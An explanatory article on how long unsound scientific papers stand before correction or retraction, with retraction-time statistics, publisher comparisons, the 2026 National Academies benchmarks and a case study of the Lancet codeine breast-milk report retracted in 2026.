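# The years between publishing an unsound scientific finding and correcting it

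## The stages between publication and correction

Scientists build on published papers long before anyone has tested every claim in them. Some of those claims are unsound, meaning that the evidence in the paper does not support them. Journals can correct or retract such a paper, but in most cases they never do, and when they do, it is often years after publication. The delay has several stages, each with its own causes, so a remedy that shortens one stage may not shorten the others.

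### How a finding enters the literature

Researchers submit a manuscript to a journal. An editor either rejects it or sends it for peer review to a few specialists in the field, usually two or three, who mostly work unpaid and anonymously. They judge whether the methods suit the question and whether the conclusions follow from the reported results. The authors revise the manuscript, and the journal publishes it if the editor accepts it. Later authors cite the paper to support their own statements, and their readers seldom check the original.

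Reviewers work from the text, the tables, the finished figures and perhaps a supplement. They do not normally see the raw data, such as individual measurements, patient records or original image files, or the analyses that the authors ran and left out. Some journals make authors deposit their data, but a reviewer usually takes the numbers in a table on trust. Susan Garfinkel, who worked at the US government's Office of Research Integrity, told the health news site STAT that a scientist submitting a paper has only their "word" to offer for its accuracy.

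In 2002, Mike Rossner, then managing editor of the *Journal of Cell Biology*, was short of time before a production deadline and opened an author's badly formatted image file to fix it himself. He noticed signs of manipulation in a western blot, a picture of protein bands. He asked the authors for the source data, which did not match the figure, according to STAT. Reviewers had presumably looked at the same figure but had no way to tell that it didn't match the data.

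Even after publication, readers often have little information with which to check a paper. *Epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* reviewed retracted clinical and translational research and found that only 11% of the articles described whether the data were available, 5% described how the researchers had captured and managed them, and 38% did not name the statistical software. The review had no comparison group of sound papers, so these figures are not evidence that poor documentation leads to retraction, but the missing details would have made those articles hard to check.

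Revision can also introduce mistakes after checking ends. In November 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, delayed their own report on correcting the scientific record by five days because some references had authors' first names wrong. Staff had added references in response to peer review, and nobody did a final check afterwards, according to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026).

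### Four ways to be unsound

The plainest case is fabrication, in which someone invents or alters data. Businesses called paper mills do this on a large scale and sell the manuscripts along with authorship. Careful reading is a weak defence, since a competent forger makes the numbers agree with the conclusion. Investigators do better when they ask for the raw data, search images for duplicated or edited regions, or test whether real measurements could have produced the reported figures. If doubts arise and an author fails to produce the original data, the National Academies' committee would let a journal treat that failure as a possible ground for retraction, according to UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions*.

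Honest error covers coding slips, wrong units and misread instruments. A second analyst can expose many of these by running the same data again, which researchers call reproducing a result. Replicating a result means repeating the study with new data, a distinction that Gizmodo's *Is Science Broken?* explains in its coverage of an earlier National Academies report. Other errors don't show up when the data are rerun, and only someone who knows the subject will spot them. The Jakarta Post's *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (2026), an opinion piece by researchers, gives the critics' side of a dispute over a 2025 paper on oil palm. By their account, the paper treated land temporarily cleared for replanting, seen by satellite, as a permanent loss of production. They say the journal declined to retract it and invited a rebuttal, which was still under review nearly a year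 later.

Explaining selective analysis and chance requires some statistics. Researchers usually test a result by computing a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the finding is false.

Effect size is how big a difference is, not how clearly it differs from zero. A common measure divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual values. On that scale, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Even a trivial effect can be statistically significant if the study is big enough.

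Statistical power is the probability that a study will reach significance if an effect of a given size exists. It rises with the number of participants. For a true effect of 0.2, a study with 25 people in each group has a power of about 10%, and reaching the customary 80% would take roughly 390 in each group. Small studies that do reach significance can also exaggerate the effect. With 25 people per group, the observed difference has to be about 0.57 to count as significant, so any significant result in the right direction overstates the true effect of 0.2 by a factor of nearly three or more.

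In selective analysis, authors try many outcomes, subgroups or rules for excluding participants and report the ones that gave significant results. They can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test twenty independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the significant outcome has no reason to doubt it. The best check is to compare the paper with a plan the authors registered before they saw the data. If there is no such plan, an outsider can analyse the full dataset under other reasonable choices and see whether the result holds.

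Chance can mislead researchers who have done everything right. Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. With 80% power, they will confirm 80 of the true ideas, but at the 0.05 threshold they will also get significant results for 45 of the 900 false ones, so 36% of their positive findings will be wrong. With 20% power, they will confirm only 20 true ideas and still get 45 false positives, so 69% of their positive findings will be wrong. Inspecting the raw data or the study plan would not identify the false findings. Only a replication can, and a failed replication shows that something is wrong but not whether the cause was luck, selection, error or fraud.

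### Corrections, expressions of concern and retractions

A correction repairs a stated error without retracting the paper. In *Corrections and Version Control*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends that editors correct errors of fact that someone should have recognised at the time of publication, post a new dated version and archive the old ones. If an honest error changes the conclusions but the underlying science still seems valid, the journal can retract the paper and republish a corrected version in its place.

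An expression of concern is an interim warning that an editor publishes when doubts about a paper are credible but the information is not yet good enough to decide between a correction and a retraction. The ICMJE introduced the term, and it entered the US National Library of Medicine's indexing system in 2004, according to the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature*. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals use, issued separate guidance on these warnings in 2025 and recommends one whenever an inquiry will take several months. Some warnings become permanent because nobody settles the question.

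A retraction is the journal's formal statement that readers can no longer rely on the paper. The paper normally stays readable, and ICMJE asks journals in *Scientific Misconduct* to keep it public and label it as retracted in the abstract, the full text and the PDF. In Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, Kristin Inman of the American Physiological Society lists the grounds for retraction under COPE's current guidance. They include clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, but also plagiarism, compromised peer review and authorship that nobody can verify, so a retracted finding may still be true. A retraction doesn't imply fraud either. Brainard and You, writing in *Science* in 2018 and quoted in slides from the National Academies, found that nearly 40% of retraction notices mentioned no misconduct.

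The line between correction and retraction is debatable. In its 2019 guidelines, COPE advised against retraction when the main findings were still reliable and a correction could fix the error. But according to UA.News, the National Academies' committee considers it inappropriate for authors to object that a flaw in one part leaves the overall conclusion intact, because a problem in one element may cast doubt on the rest.

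In a failed replication, other researchers repeat the study with new data, do not find the effect, and publish their own paper, often in a different journal. The original paper remains unchanged. A failed replication is not by itself a ground for retraction, which is reasonable because a replication with 80% power will miss a real effect one time in five, and the new participants or conditions may differ in some way that matters. Authors who accurately reported what they saw have also made no factual error, even if their result was due to chance. The ICMJE does not treat matters of debate and evolving science as errors, and directs them to letters, online forums and new publications. If the failed replication prompts someone to look closer and find impossible numbers, the journal has grounds to act. Otherwise, a finding produced by chance is never formally corrected or retracted, and often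 neither is one produced by selective analysis.

### Detection lag, correction lag and persistence

Detection lag is the time from publication to the first specific public evidence that a finding is unsound. Correction lag is the time from that evidence to a formal notice on the paper. Persistence is the continued use of the finding as support after someone has refuted it or a journal has retracted it.

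| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | A journal publishes a trial in which a supplement halves the number of days with migraine | – |
| June 2016 | A statistician shows publicly that the trial's averages are impossible for that number of patients | 4 years 3 months (detection lag) |
| December 2018 | The journal retracts the paper | 2 years 6 months (correction lag) |
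| May 2024 | A treatment guideline cites the trial as support, the last document to do so | 5 years 5 months (persistence) |

The finding was in use for 12 years and 2 months. Its "time to retraction" was 6 years and 9 months. (Strictly, persistence began in June 2016, since doctors could go on relying on the trial after the statistician had refuted it. The table counts it from the retraction so that no month appears twice.)

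Critics expose a second hypothetical paper, also from March 2012, within three months, but the journal then takes six and a half years to retract it. The time to retraction is again 6 years and 9 months. Open data or better screening might have saved years in the migraine case but would have saved almost no time here, because the editors caused most of the delay. An average over both papers would not show which problem to work on, and it would leave out any years of use after the retraction notice.

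בליזובסקי (2026), in *האקדמיות בארה"ב*, follows a real paper through the same stages. In September 2021 *Scientific Reports* published a claim that an asteroid exploding in the air had destroyed Tall el-Hammam, an ancient city near the Dead Sea. In 2022 the same journal published a paper pointing out errors in the data analysis, and in April 2025 it retracted the original. The detection lag was at most about 15 months, and the correction lag was well over half of the three and a half years between publication and retraction.

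Sometimes a journal knows about a problem in a paper before the public does. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist and later president of Stanford University, contacted *Cell* in 2015 about images in a 1999 paper, and *Cell* decided that no action was needed. In 2016 he and *Science* agreed on corrections to two papers from 2001, but the journal never posted them. STAT reports that *Science* could not explain why because it keeps emails for only five years. Both journals published expressions of concern after Stanford opened an investigation in late 2022.

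Part of the delay in correcting a paper comes from following a fair process. According to Science Editor, Barbara Jasny, then deputy editor of *Science*, warned other editors at a seminar that rapid online retraction can do harm. COPE asks for a notice "as soon as possible" once the editor is convinced that a retraction is warranted. In its 2025 guidelines, it tells editors not to wait for uncooperative authors or an unfinished university inquiry, but it sets no deadline. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many problematic papers, called the timing advice too vague and said that the notice can take many months even after a decision to retract.

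In *Corrections and Retractions*, a National Academies committee proposed that editors assess a concern within 4 weeks, publish a final or interim notice or be close to a decision within 12, and resolve most cases within 25. The committee also wants editors to judge whether a paper is reliable separately from any inquiry into blame, so that they don't have to wait for a verdict on intent. These proposals would shorten only the correction lag, because they apply once an editor learns of a concern. A long detection lag can also mean that no correction is made. For papers more than about ten years old, the ICMJE accepts that an editor may reasonably decide that none is warranted, since the authors or the data may be unavailable.

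Unsound findings persist after a retraction notice appears. *Research Misconduct and Medical Journals* (2025) reports that of 652 verified citations of a COVID-19 paper that *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted, only 115 noted the retraction, and 355 came more than three months after it.

The stages are harder to measure across many papers than to define. Retractions come about 2.4 years after publication on average, but nobody has comparable data on how long journals take to act once they know of a problem. According to 文 (2026), in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, this is because journals do not usually disclose when they learned of a problem.

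The average also leaves out the majority of unsound papers, which no journal has retracted. Price (2025), in *Why Retractions Data Could Be A Powerful Tool For Cleaning Up Science*, quotes an estimate from *Nature* that volunteer investigators have found flaws in hundreds of thousands of papers over a decade. The database of Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, lists a little over 64,000 retractions, for all years and all reasons. Not every flaw makes a finding unsound, so these two numbers can't be used to calculate the share of unsound papers that journals retract. But the estimate covers only papers that somebody has checked, and journals retract fewer than 0.22% of the papers from any one year.

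## How long retraction takes across the published record

Researchers who measure retraction times mostly use the Retraction Watch database. Crossref, a non-profit that registers identifiers for scholarly papers, acquired it in 2023 and made the data open. An entry gives the date of the paper, the date of the notice and one or more reasons from a list of 111. It doesn't give the date the journal heard of the problem, so the time between the two dates combines the detection lag and the correction lag.

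### Averages and the long tail

*Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) examines 25,480 retracted research articles from the database, covering 1923 to 2023. The mean time to retraction was about 1,045 days, or 2.9 years, with a standard deviation of 1,225 days. Journals retracted a quarter of the articles within 285 days and half within 640, but the slowest quarter took more than 1,387 days. The longest delay was 81 years.

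A lag can't be less than zero but has no upper limit, so a few very long lags pull the mean well above the median. The 81-year case alone adds more than a day to the mean of all 25,480 articles. A case report on codeine in breast milk, published in 2006 and retracted in 2026, would add as much to the total as eleven papers at the median. The median better shows how long a typical retracted paper stands, while the mean is more useful for estimating total exposure. Together, the 25,480 articles stood unretracted for about 73,000 years.

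Other estimates fall in the same range. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found a median of about 2.0 years over the last decade, with a confidence interval of 1.0 to 3.0. It used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works that takes its retraction labels from the same database. Accounts of the National Academies' November 2026 report differ on the mean. UA.News and 文 give 2.4 years, while LaLIST's *Les articles de recherche erronés devraient être rétractés plus rapidement* (2026), a French summary of coverage in *Science*, gives three. Some of the spread may come from which documents each count includes. Joëts and Mignon left out conference papers, but the database includes thousands that one publisher retracted within weeks.

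### Which papers journals retract sooner

Joëts and Mignon studied the time until a paper is retracted using survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed to study the time until a patient dies. They began with a Kaplan-Meier curve, which plots the share of papers still unretracted at each age. The curve falls steeply in the first few years and then flattens.

To compare kinds of paper, they tried the Cox model, which works with the hazard, the rate at which journals retract papers that have stood until then:

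h(t | X) = h₀(t) exp(β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ)

In this formula, h₀(t) is the hazard for a baseline paper of age t, and the Xs are features such as the authors' region or the reason for retraction. The model assumes that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age, which was not true of these papers. After comparing several alternatives, Joëts and Mignon settled on an accelerated failure time model, which predicts the time itself:

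log(t) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ + σε

The last term is random variation. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so each feature lengthens or shortens the lag by a fixed percentage.

Among the reasons for retraction, problems with data had the longest delays, 50.9% longer than for papers listed simply as withdrawn. A paper that would otherwise have stood for 600 days would stand for about 905. Plagiarism added 12.5%, problems with results 3.8%, and an investigation by the journal or publisher 15.9%. Journals acted 16.6% sooner on referencing errors and 35.6% sooner when the notice gave no reason. The difference between data problems and referencing errors is roughly what one would expect, since an editor can confirm a bad reference from the paper itself but may need the authors' records to settle a question about data.

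The comparisons of retraction times between fields are weak. Joëts and Mignon found no significant differences between fields in the full sample. Among papers retracted after two to five years, those in computer science took 63.9% longer than those in geography, but geography makes up only 0.02% of the articles, or about five papers. Grouping papers by retraction time also distorts estimates of what affects that time.

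The result for journals also has a problem. In the model, subscription journals retract papers 29.2% faster than open-access ones, but it counts only 841 articles as coming from subscription journals. That would put about 97% of retracted articles in open-access journals, which is hard to believe. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, used the same database and found that it marks only 1.2% of Elsevier's retractions as paywalled, although Elsevier publishes many subscription journals. The label probably describes access to the retraction notice, not the journal's business model. If so, the 29.2% figure is not evidence that subscription journals correct their papers faster.

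### Why recent papers seem to fare better

Joëts and Mignon also found that the lag shrank by 7% with each later year of publication, which would roughly halve it over ten years. They credit closer scrutiny and changing journal standards. These may explain part of the decline, but some decline would appear even if journals never got faster at retracting papers.

If journals eventually retract 40 of each year's papers, ten after 1 year, ten after 3, ten after 5 and ten after 11, the average delay is 5 years. A researcher who downloads the list of retractions at the end of 2025 will see a different average.

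| Papers published at the end of | Years observed | Retractions so far | Average lag so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 12 | 40 | 5 years |
| 2019 | 6 | 30 | 3 years |
| 2021 | 4 | 20 | 2 years |
| 2023 | 2 | 10 | 1 year |

Retraction appears to have become five times as fast in a decade only because the slow retractions of recent papers haven't happened yet. Statisticians call a case right-censored when observation stops before the event, so they know only that the lag is longer than the time observed. Survival models can allow for this if the data include papers not yet retracted, so that an unretracted paper from 2021 counts as having stood for at least four years. But a sample of retracted papers leaves these cases out, a problem called truncation, and the models that Joëts and Mignon describe include no correction for it. Some of their 7% is therefore probably an artefact.

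Venturini and colleagues limited the problem by leaving out papers published after 2021. They grouped papers by year of publication and estimated that the share eventually retracted doubled about every 5.6 years between 1992 and 2021, reaching 0.12%. Even this cut-off is a little too recent. Their data come from October 2025, less than four years after the last papers appeared, and a quarter of the retractions in Joëts and Mignon's sample took longer than 3.8 years. The growth in retractions also shortens the average lag across the whole list, because recent papers, which can only have short lags, make up a growing share of it.

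The published average time to retraction counts only retracted papers, and waiting longer would not add the ones that nobody has caught. If journals eventually retract one unsound paper in ten, unsound papers as a group have no median time to retraction, because most are never retracted. Better detection could improve the literature and still raise the published average. When volunteers find duplicated images in old papers, the resulting retractions come ten or fifteen years after publication.

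### Publishers and paper mills

Oppenlaender compared 46,087 retractions at ten publishers, using the database as it stood in February 2026.

| Publisher | Retractions | Retractions per 10,000 publications | Median lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.70 | 41 |
| ACM | 354 | 5.65 | 189 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.02 | 480 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 3.97 | 558 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.06 | 643 |
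| IOS Press | 1,671 | 283.77 | 651 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.50 | 758 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 5.46 | 818 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.21 | 940 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 26.82 | 1,568 |

The retraction times in the last column depend partly on which papers a publisher retracts, so they don't rank publishers by diligence. PLoS, a non-profit open-access publisher, is the slowest at 4.3 years, but it retracts nearly seven times as many papers per 10,000 as Elsevier. Its most common reasons are concerns about data and duplicated images, and a publisher that acts on old complaints of this kind will have long retraction times. ACM, a computing society, looks quick because 347 of its 354 retractions came in a single quarter of 2021, when it withdrew two sets of conference proceedings over compromised peer review. The time to retraction also leaves out earlier warnings. Expressions of concern make up 27.3% of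 SAGE's entries in the database, more than at any other publisher in the table, so some of its readers may have known of a problem well before a retraction.

Hindawi accounts for a quarter of the retractions in the table. Paper mills had placed manuscripts in its journals on a large scale, and investigations after Wiley bought the company led to mass retractions in 2022 and 2023. About 3.2% of what Hindawi published has now been retracted. The notices cite unreliable results or conclusions in 92% of cases and concerns about peer review in 77%.

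These retractions changed the worldwide totals. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record, while UA.News reports just over 5,000 for 2025. Part of the 2023 total came from clearing a backlog, so the fall is not evidence that half as much unsound work is appearing. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), a post on the blog of the publisher MDPI, also cautions that mass retractions skew the data.

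Mass retractions can shorten the median lag even when no one has examined papers sooner. Investigators who uncover a paper mill can find hundreds of its papers at once, whatever their age. If a mill places papers at a steady rate for two years until the publisher discovers it, and the publisher retracts them all six months later, the lags will range from six months to two and a half years, with a median of 18 months. The newest papers will have short lags only because they appeared just before the discovery. Hindawi's median lag of 480 days is shorter than that of seven of the other nine publishers, so its papers lower the combined median. They probably also contribute to the speed-up that Joëts and Mignon found, since that study's sample runs to 2023 and the mass retractions mainly affected recent papers.

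### What a 25-week limit would change

The National Academies' November 2026 report, *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, is the most prominent attempt so far to set a time limit for editors. The cell biologist Randy Schekman chaired the committee, and the sponsors included the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

The National Academies' benchmarks of 4, 12 and 25 weeks all start when an editor becomes aware of a concern. Under the National Academies' own summary, an interim notice is acceptable at 12 weeks, though some press accounts treat that point as the deadline for finishing most reviews. According to UA.News, weeks five to eight are for contacting the authors and considering their reply.

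The new limit of 25 weeks, or 175 days, is a little over a quarter of Joëts and Mignon's median of 640 days. If editors had spent 175 days on the median paper, it would have stood for about 465 days before the journal learned of any problem, and the limit would have saved no time. If the journal had learned of the problem after 100 days, the limit would have saved a year. Nobody can say which case is more typical. The committee wants journals to disclose when they learned of a problem, which would answer the question, and LaLIST also mentions public performance indicators.

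Individual cases suggest that a 25-week limit could save a lot of time. Critics published their objections to the Tall el-Hammam paper in 2022, and the retraction that בליזובסקי describes came in April 2025. Even if the objections had appeared on the last day of 2022, the limit would have brought the retraction forward by about 22 months. The researchers writing in The Jakarta Post say that a 2023 *Nature* paper overstated deforestation from rubber plantations because of sampling errors. Their correction appeared almost two years later, by which time other authors had cited the paper 98 times.

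According to 文, the committee recommends that journals search for problems that nobody has reported, for instance by auditing a whole journal or monitoring social media and sites where readers post criticism. The time limits apply mainly to complaints about single papers, so a case on the scale of Hindawi could take much longer.

The main practical objection is that editors already have too much to do. The bioethicist Lisa Rasmussen called the timelines reasonable under the best conditions but said that growing numbers of manuscripts and complaints were overloading editors, according to UA.News. Experts told STAT much the same in 2023. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, has added more than a million papers a year since 2011. Hanson, a researcher quoted in The Scientist, considers this growth a more pressing problem than retraction. He thinks scientists move on from bad studies anyway,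 and he would settle for an editorial note of concern on fraudulent papers. A note takes less work than a full inquiry, and the committee's 12-week benchmark allows for one, but it leaves open whether the paper is reliable.

The overload objection is a good reason to doubt that journals will meet the benchmarks with their present staff, but a weaker reason to reject the benchmarks. Overloaded editors still have to decide which complaints to handle first, and a complaint can now wait for years without breaking any rule. Oppenlaender argues that IEEE, an engineering society, has shown that a publisher can retract papers quickly and in large numbers. IEEE's median time to retraction is 41 days, including the time for detection, which is well within 25 weeks. But the database lists 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions as having notices with little or no information, so readers often can't tell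 what was wrong with the paper.

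## A case report on codeine in breast milk, 2006 to 2026

In November 2026, *The Lancet* retracted a one-page case report it had published in August 2006, one of the slowest retractions on record. The report attributed a newborn's death to morphine in the milk of his mother, who was taking codeine. Doctors had published a specific objection in the same journal in 2008, so the correction came about eighteen years after the problem was detected.

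### The death and the proposed explanation

Rani Jamieson gave birth to her son Tariq in Toronto on 18 April 2005, and he died on 30 April. She was taking Tylenol 3, a tablet that combines codeine with acetaminophen (paracetamol), for pain after an episiotomy, a surgical cut made during birth. *Study finds codeine harmful to some breast-fed babies* (Priest, 2008) gives her account. She halved the dose on the second day. Tariq later became groggy and fed poorly, and a paediatrician who saw him about 12 hours before he died did not recognise the signs.

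Gideon Koren recounted in MDedge's *Morphine Poisoning via Breast Milk* that the coroner found an extremely high level of morphine in the baby's blood and contacted him. Koren was a paediatrician and pharmacologist who had founded the Motherisk drug-testing laboratory at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids). He and four co-authors published *Pharmacogenetics of morphine poisoning in a breastfed neonate of a codeine-prescribed mother* on 19 August 2006.

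Codeine is a weak painkiller until a liver enzyme called CYP2D6 turns some of it, usually 5% to 15% of a dose, into morphine. Some people carry extra working copies of the gene for the enzyme and make more morphine from the same tablet. Doctors call them ultra-rapid metabolisers, and a genetic test showed that Jamieson was one. Milk she had frozen three days before the death contained 87 micrograms of morphine per litre, and the baby's blood contained 70. The blood of newborns who receive morphine for pain contains about 10 to 12. Koren's team concluded that Jamieson had made unusually large amounts of morphine, which passed into her milk and poisoned the baby.

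Doctors had reason to find this believable, because codeine has killed children who took it themselves. *Codeine and Metabolite Concentrations in the Breastfed Neonate* (Anderson and Hannam, 2026) cites three children who died after tonsil and adenoid surgery. They were ultra-rapid metabolisers, and their blood contained 17 to 30 micrograms of morphine per litre. The Toronto explanation also required the drug to reach the baby through milk.

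### The toxicological objection

The problem with the case report is that milk carries very little of the drug. Zipursky and Juurlink (2020), in *The Implausibility of Neonatal Opioid Toxicity from Breastfeeding*, calculated the dose from the frozen sample. If the baby had drunk a full litre a day, about twice the expected amount for his size, he would have swallowed 87 micrograms of morphine. That is less than 3% of the suggested maximum oral dose for a four-kilogram baby, which is 3,200 micrograms a day.

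The mother's genes make only a modest difference to this calculation. In a study of 26 people who each took one 30 mg dose of codeine, ultra-rapid metabolisers had 45% more total exposure to morphine than people with normal metabolism. Other researchers had measured morphine in breastfed newborns whose mothers took 60 mg of codeine every four to six hours, and the highest value was 2.2 micrograms per litre. Adding 45% to that value gives about 3.2, still far below 70.

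Morphine could still build up in a baby unable to excrete it. In 2009 Willmann and colleagues modelled an extreme case, with a mother who metabolised codeine ultra-rapidly and a baby who cleared no morphine, and reached 54 micrograms per litre after 14 days. They used too low a dose for the mother because the *Lancet* report misstated how often she took the tablets, so a corrected model would give a higher figure. But that figure would still depend on the baby clearing no morphine, and Tariq's paediatrician had noted five wet nappies the day before he died.

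The baby's codeine level is stronger evidence than any of this. The original toxicology report recorded 300 micrograms of codeine per litre of blood, roughly 50 times the peak that researchers have seen in breastfed newborns. The mother's ultra-rapid metabolism can't explain that level, because converting codeine to morphine faster doesn't leave more codeine to pass into her milk. The baby had normal CYP2D6 genes and could have made the morphine himself from codeine that reached him by a route other than breast milk.

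His blood also contained 5.9 milligrams of acetaminophen per litre, about the level expected shortly after a normal dose. A breastfed baby gets at most 5% of the mother's dose, adjusted for weight. Koren and his colleagues answered that drug concentrations can change after death. According to Zipursky and Juurlink, studies of acetaminophen, including the one that Koren cited, show little such change when the blood is drawn within 24 hours, as it was here.

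A newer model supports the objection. Anderson and Hannam simulated a five-day-old baby whose mother takes 240 mg of codeine a day, twice what Jamieson took after the second day. They predicted 0.3 to 0.7 micrograms of morphine per litre of the baby's blood, whatever the mother's genes. For an ultra-rapid mother, they predicted about 65 micrograms of morphine per litre of milk, so the 87 in the frozen sample is not absurd. It is implausible, though, that such milk produced the morphine level measured in Tariq's blood. They also predicted about 230 micrograms of codeine per litre of milk, which means that Tariq's blood probably had a higher concentration of codeine than the milk he was drinking. The model uses typical values and can't exclude an exceptional infant, but Tariq would have to have been very exceptional to have about a hundred times the predicted level of morphine in his blood.

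### Two years to detect, eighteen to correct

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | *The Lancet* publishes the case report | Detection lag begins |
| 2008 | Edinburgh physicians dispute the explanation in *The Lancet* | Detection lag ends after about 2 years, and correction lag begins |
| 2008 to 2010 | Regulators warn against codeine during breastfeeding | Correction lag |
| 2020 | Zipursky and Juurlink publish the baby's codeine level, and Juurlink asks for a retraction | Correction lag |
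| January 2026 | A former student of Koren alleges falsification, and *The New Yorker* publishes an investigation | Correction lag |
| 3 February 2026 | *The Lancet* publishes an expression of concern | First formal notice, about 17½ years after the Edinburgh letter |
| November 2026 | SickKids finds falsification and *The Lancet* retracts the report | Final notice, 9½ months later |

In the Edinburgh letter, the toxicologist Nicholas Bateman and two colleagues doubted that milk could deliver a fatal dose. They could point to the acetaminophen level because Koren's group had published it in 2007, in a longer account of the case for *Canadian Family Physician*. Koren replied that the mother was an ultra-rapid metaboliser, according to Retraction Watch's *Lancet flags long-scrutinized report of infant poisoned by opioids in breast milk* (2026). Readers still did not have the codeine level,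 which would have helped them judge between the objection and the reply.

Detection seems to date from the letter, since it gave a specific reason to doubt the conclusion and an editor could have asked for the full toxicology report. The missing codeine level mainly slowed the correction. Detection could arguably be dated to 2020 instead, when that level appeared in print, which would make the detection lag about 14 years and the correction lag about 6.

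Regulators went ahead with warnings. Priest reports that by August 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration required package inserts for prescription codeine to mention ultra-rapid metabolism, and Health Canada was considering a change to its labels. New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, described the *Lancet* case in *Codeine and Breastfeeding* (2010) and wrote of "fatal cases" in the plural, although Zipursky and Juurlink later found no other confirmed death of a newborn. Singapore's regulator, HSA, also described the case in its warning, *Codeine toxicity in breastfed infants*. *Update of the Scientific Opinion on opium alkaloids in poppy seeds*, a European food-safety assessment from 2018, cites the case as evidence of the danger to breastfed babies.

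Meanwhile, Koren's other work had fallen into disrepute. He left SickKids in 2015 after an investigation found Motherisk's test results "inadequate and unreliable", and the hospital began to examine more than 400 of his papers. In a 2018 statement, *Update on Matters Related to Dr. Koren's Research*, the hospital warned that it might be unable to get the raw data for older papers. A toxicology report did exist for the codeine case, and David Juurlink, a physician and toxicologist at the University of Toronto, used it in the 2020 review.

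Three journals then faced much the same evidence, which made this close to a natural experiment. *Canadian Family Physician* and the *Canadian Pharmacists Journal* had both published columns by Koren's group about the case. They asked two outside experts to review the matter and retracted the columns in the same year, citing "clear evidence that the findings are unreliable". *The Lancet* passed Juurlink's request to SickKids, which called the matter a scientific disagreement and saw no need for a retraction. Juurlink told Retraction Watch that the hospital had only asked Koren and three co-authors whether they stood by their findings. Juurlink is a critic, but even if his description is unfair, a hospital is not well placed to judge a report from its own laboratory.

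According to Global News, SickKids has since explained that its first inquiry dealt with scientific rigour and its second with a specific complaint about omitted data. This explains the different verdicts but not the delay. The 2020 review stated plainly that the codeine level came from the toxicology report and had not been reported before. Anyone who read the review could see that the *Lancet* paper had left out a result that counted against it. Six years later, the hospital investigated the same omission after it was raised as an allegation of misconduct.

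Parvaz Madadi made the allegation. She had begun working with Koren as a graduate student just before the report appeared, and later co-authored several papers with him on the subject. Her name was also on the two retracted columns, though she told *The New Yorker* that she had written neither. After reviewing her past work, she wrote to *The Lancet* on 20 January 2026, alleging that Koren had falsified toxicological data and asking for a retraction. *The New Yorker* published Ben Taub's investigation days later. Madadi has since written about the episode in *20 years later, reflections on the retracted Lancet case report about codeine* (2026), a guest post on Retraction Watch.

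*The Lancet* published its expression of concern two weeks after her letter and retracted the report after ten months, which is still well over the 25 weeks that the National Academies propose. The letter and the article appeared too close together for anyone to separate their effects. Juurlink had made the scientific case for years without getting a notice on the paper.

### What the report left out

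The second inquiry found that the published report omitted three results:

- the concentration of codeine in the baby's blood
- the concentration of acetaminophen in his blood
- the identification of codeine in his stomach contents

SickKids said that this "constituted falsification", which research-integrity policies generally define to include leaving out data in a way that misrepresents the research, as well as altering it. According to Head Topics' *The Lancet Retracts 2006 Study Linking Breast Milk Codeine to Infant Death*, the retraction notice states that readers lacked the information to judge whether the conclusions were valid. Madadi's letter had also raised authorship and ethical concerns, but the investigators could not fully pursue them because Koren was unlikely to participate meaningfully.

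Of the three omissions, the two blood concentrations are the most serious because they make the milk explanation so hard to believe. Without them, a reader saw high morphine in the milk, high morphine in the baby and a gene that seemed to connect the two. The codeine in the stomach matters less. Breast milk contains some codeine, so finding it there is compatible with either explanation, and the test recorded only its presence.

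Jamieson disputes that anyone hid the results. She still has the original manuscript, and she told Global News that it contained the "so-called missing data" but that the journal wanted the paper cut to one page. *The Lancet* confirmed part of this account, saying that an editor had asked for the submitted research article to be shortened to a case report because it concerned a single patient. The journal added that authors remain responsible for the completeness of what they publish, even when they shorten it at the journal's request.

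If Jamieson is right about the manuscript, the authors were not hiding the results from the editors, which weakens the case that they meant to deceive. It also means that *The Lancet* once had the missing figures and could have looked for them when the Edinburgh letter arrived. But a word limit is a poor explanation for leaving out these figures, since two concentrations fit in one sentence. Koren's group also had about three pages in *Canadian Family Physician* the following year, where they gave the acetaminophen level and again left out the codeine level.

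### "Baby boy blue"

For years an invented case seemed to support the *Lancet* report. In 2010 *Paediatrics & Child Health*, the journal of the Canadian Paediatric Society, published "Baby boy blue", about an infant who showed signs of opioid exposure while his breastfeeding mother was taking acetaminophen with codeine. Koren and Michael Rieder, who is now an associate editor of the journal, were co-authors.

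The article belonged to a series in which each article opened with a short case, followed by teaching points and national surveillance data. Peer reviewers had approved the articles, none of which included a notice that the case was fictional, according to Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published...* (2026). Juurlink found out by chance when he shared a taxi with Rieder at a meeting in Ottawa and asked about the case. Rieder answered, "Oh, we made it up." In a later email, Rieder described the case as a "cautionary tale" for teaching, Western Standard reports.

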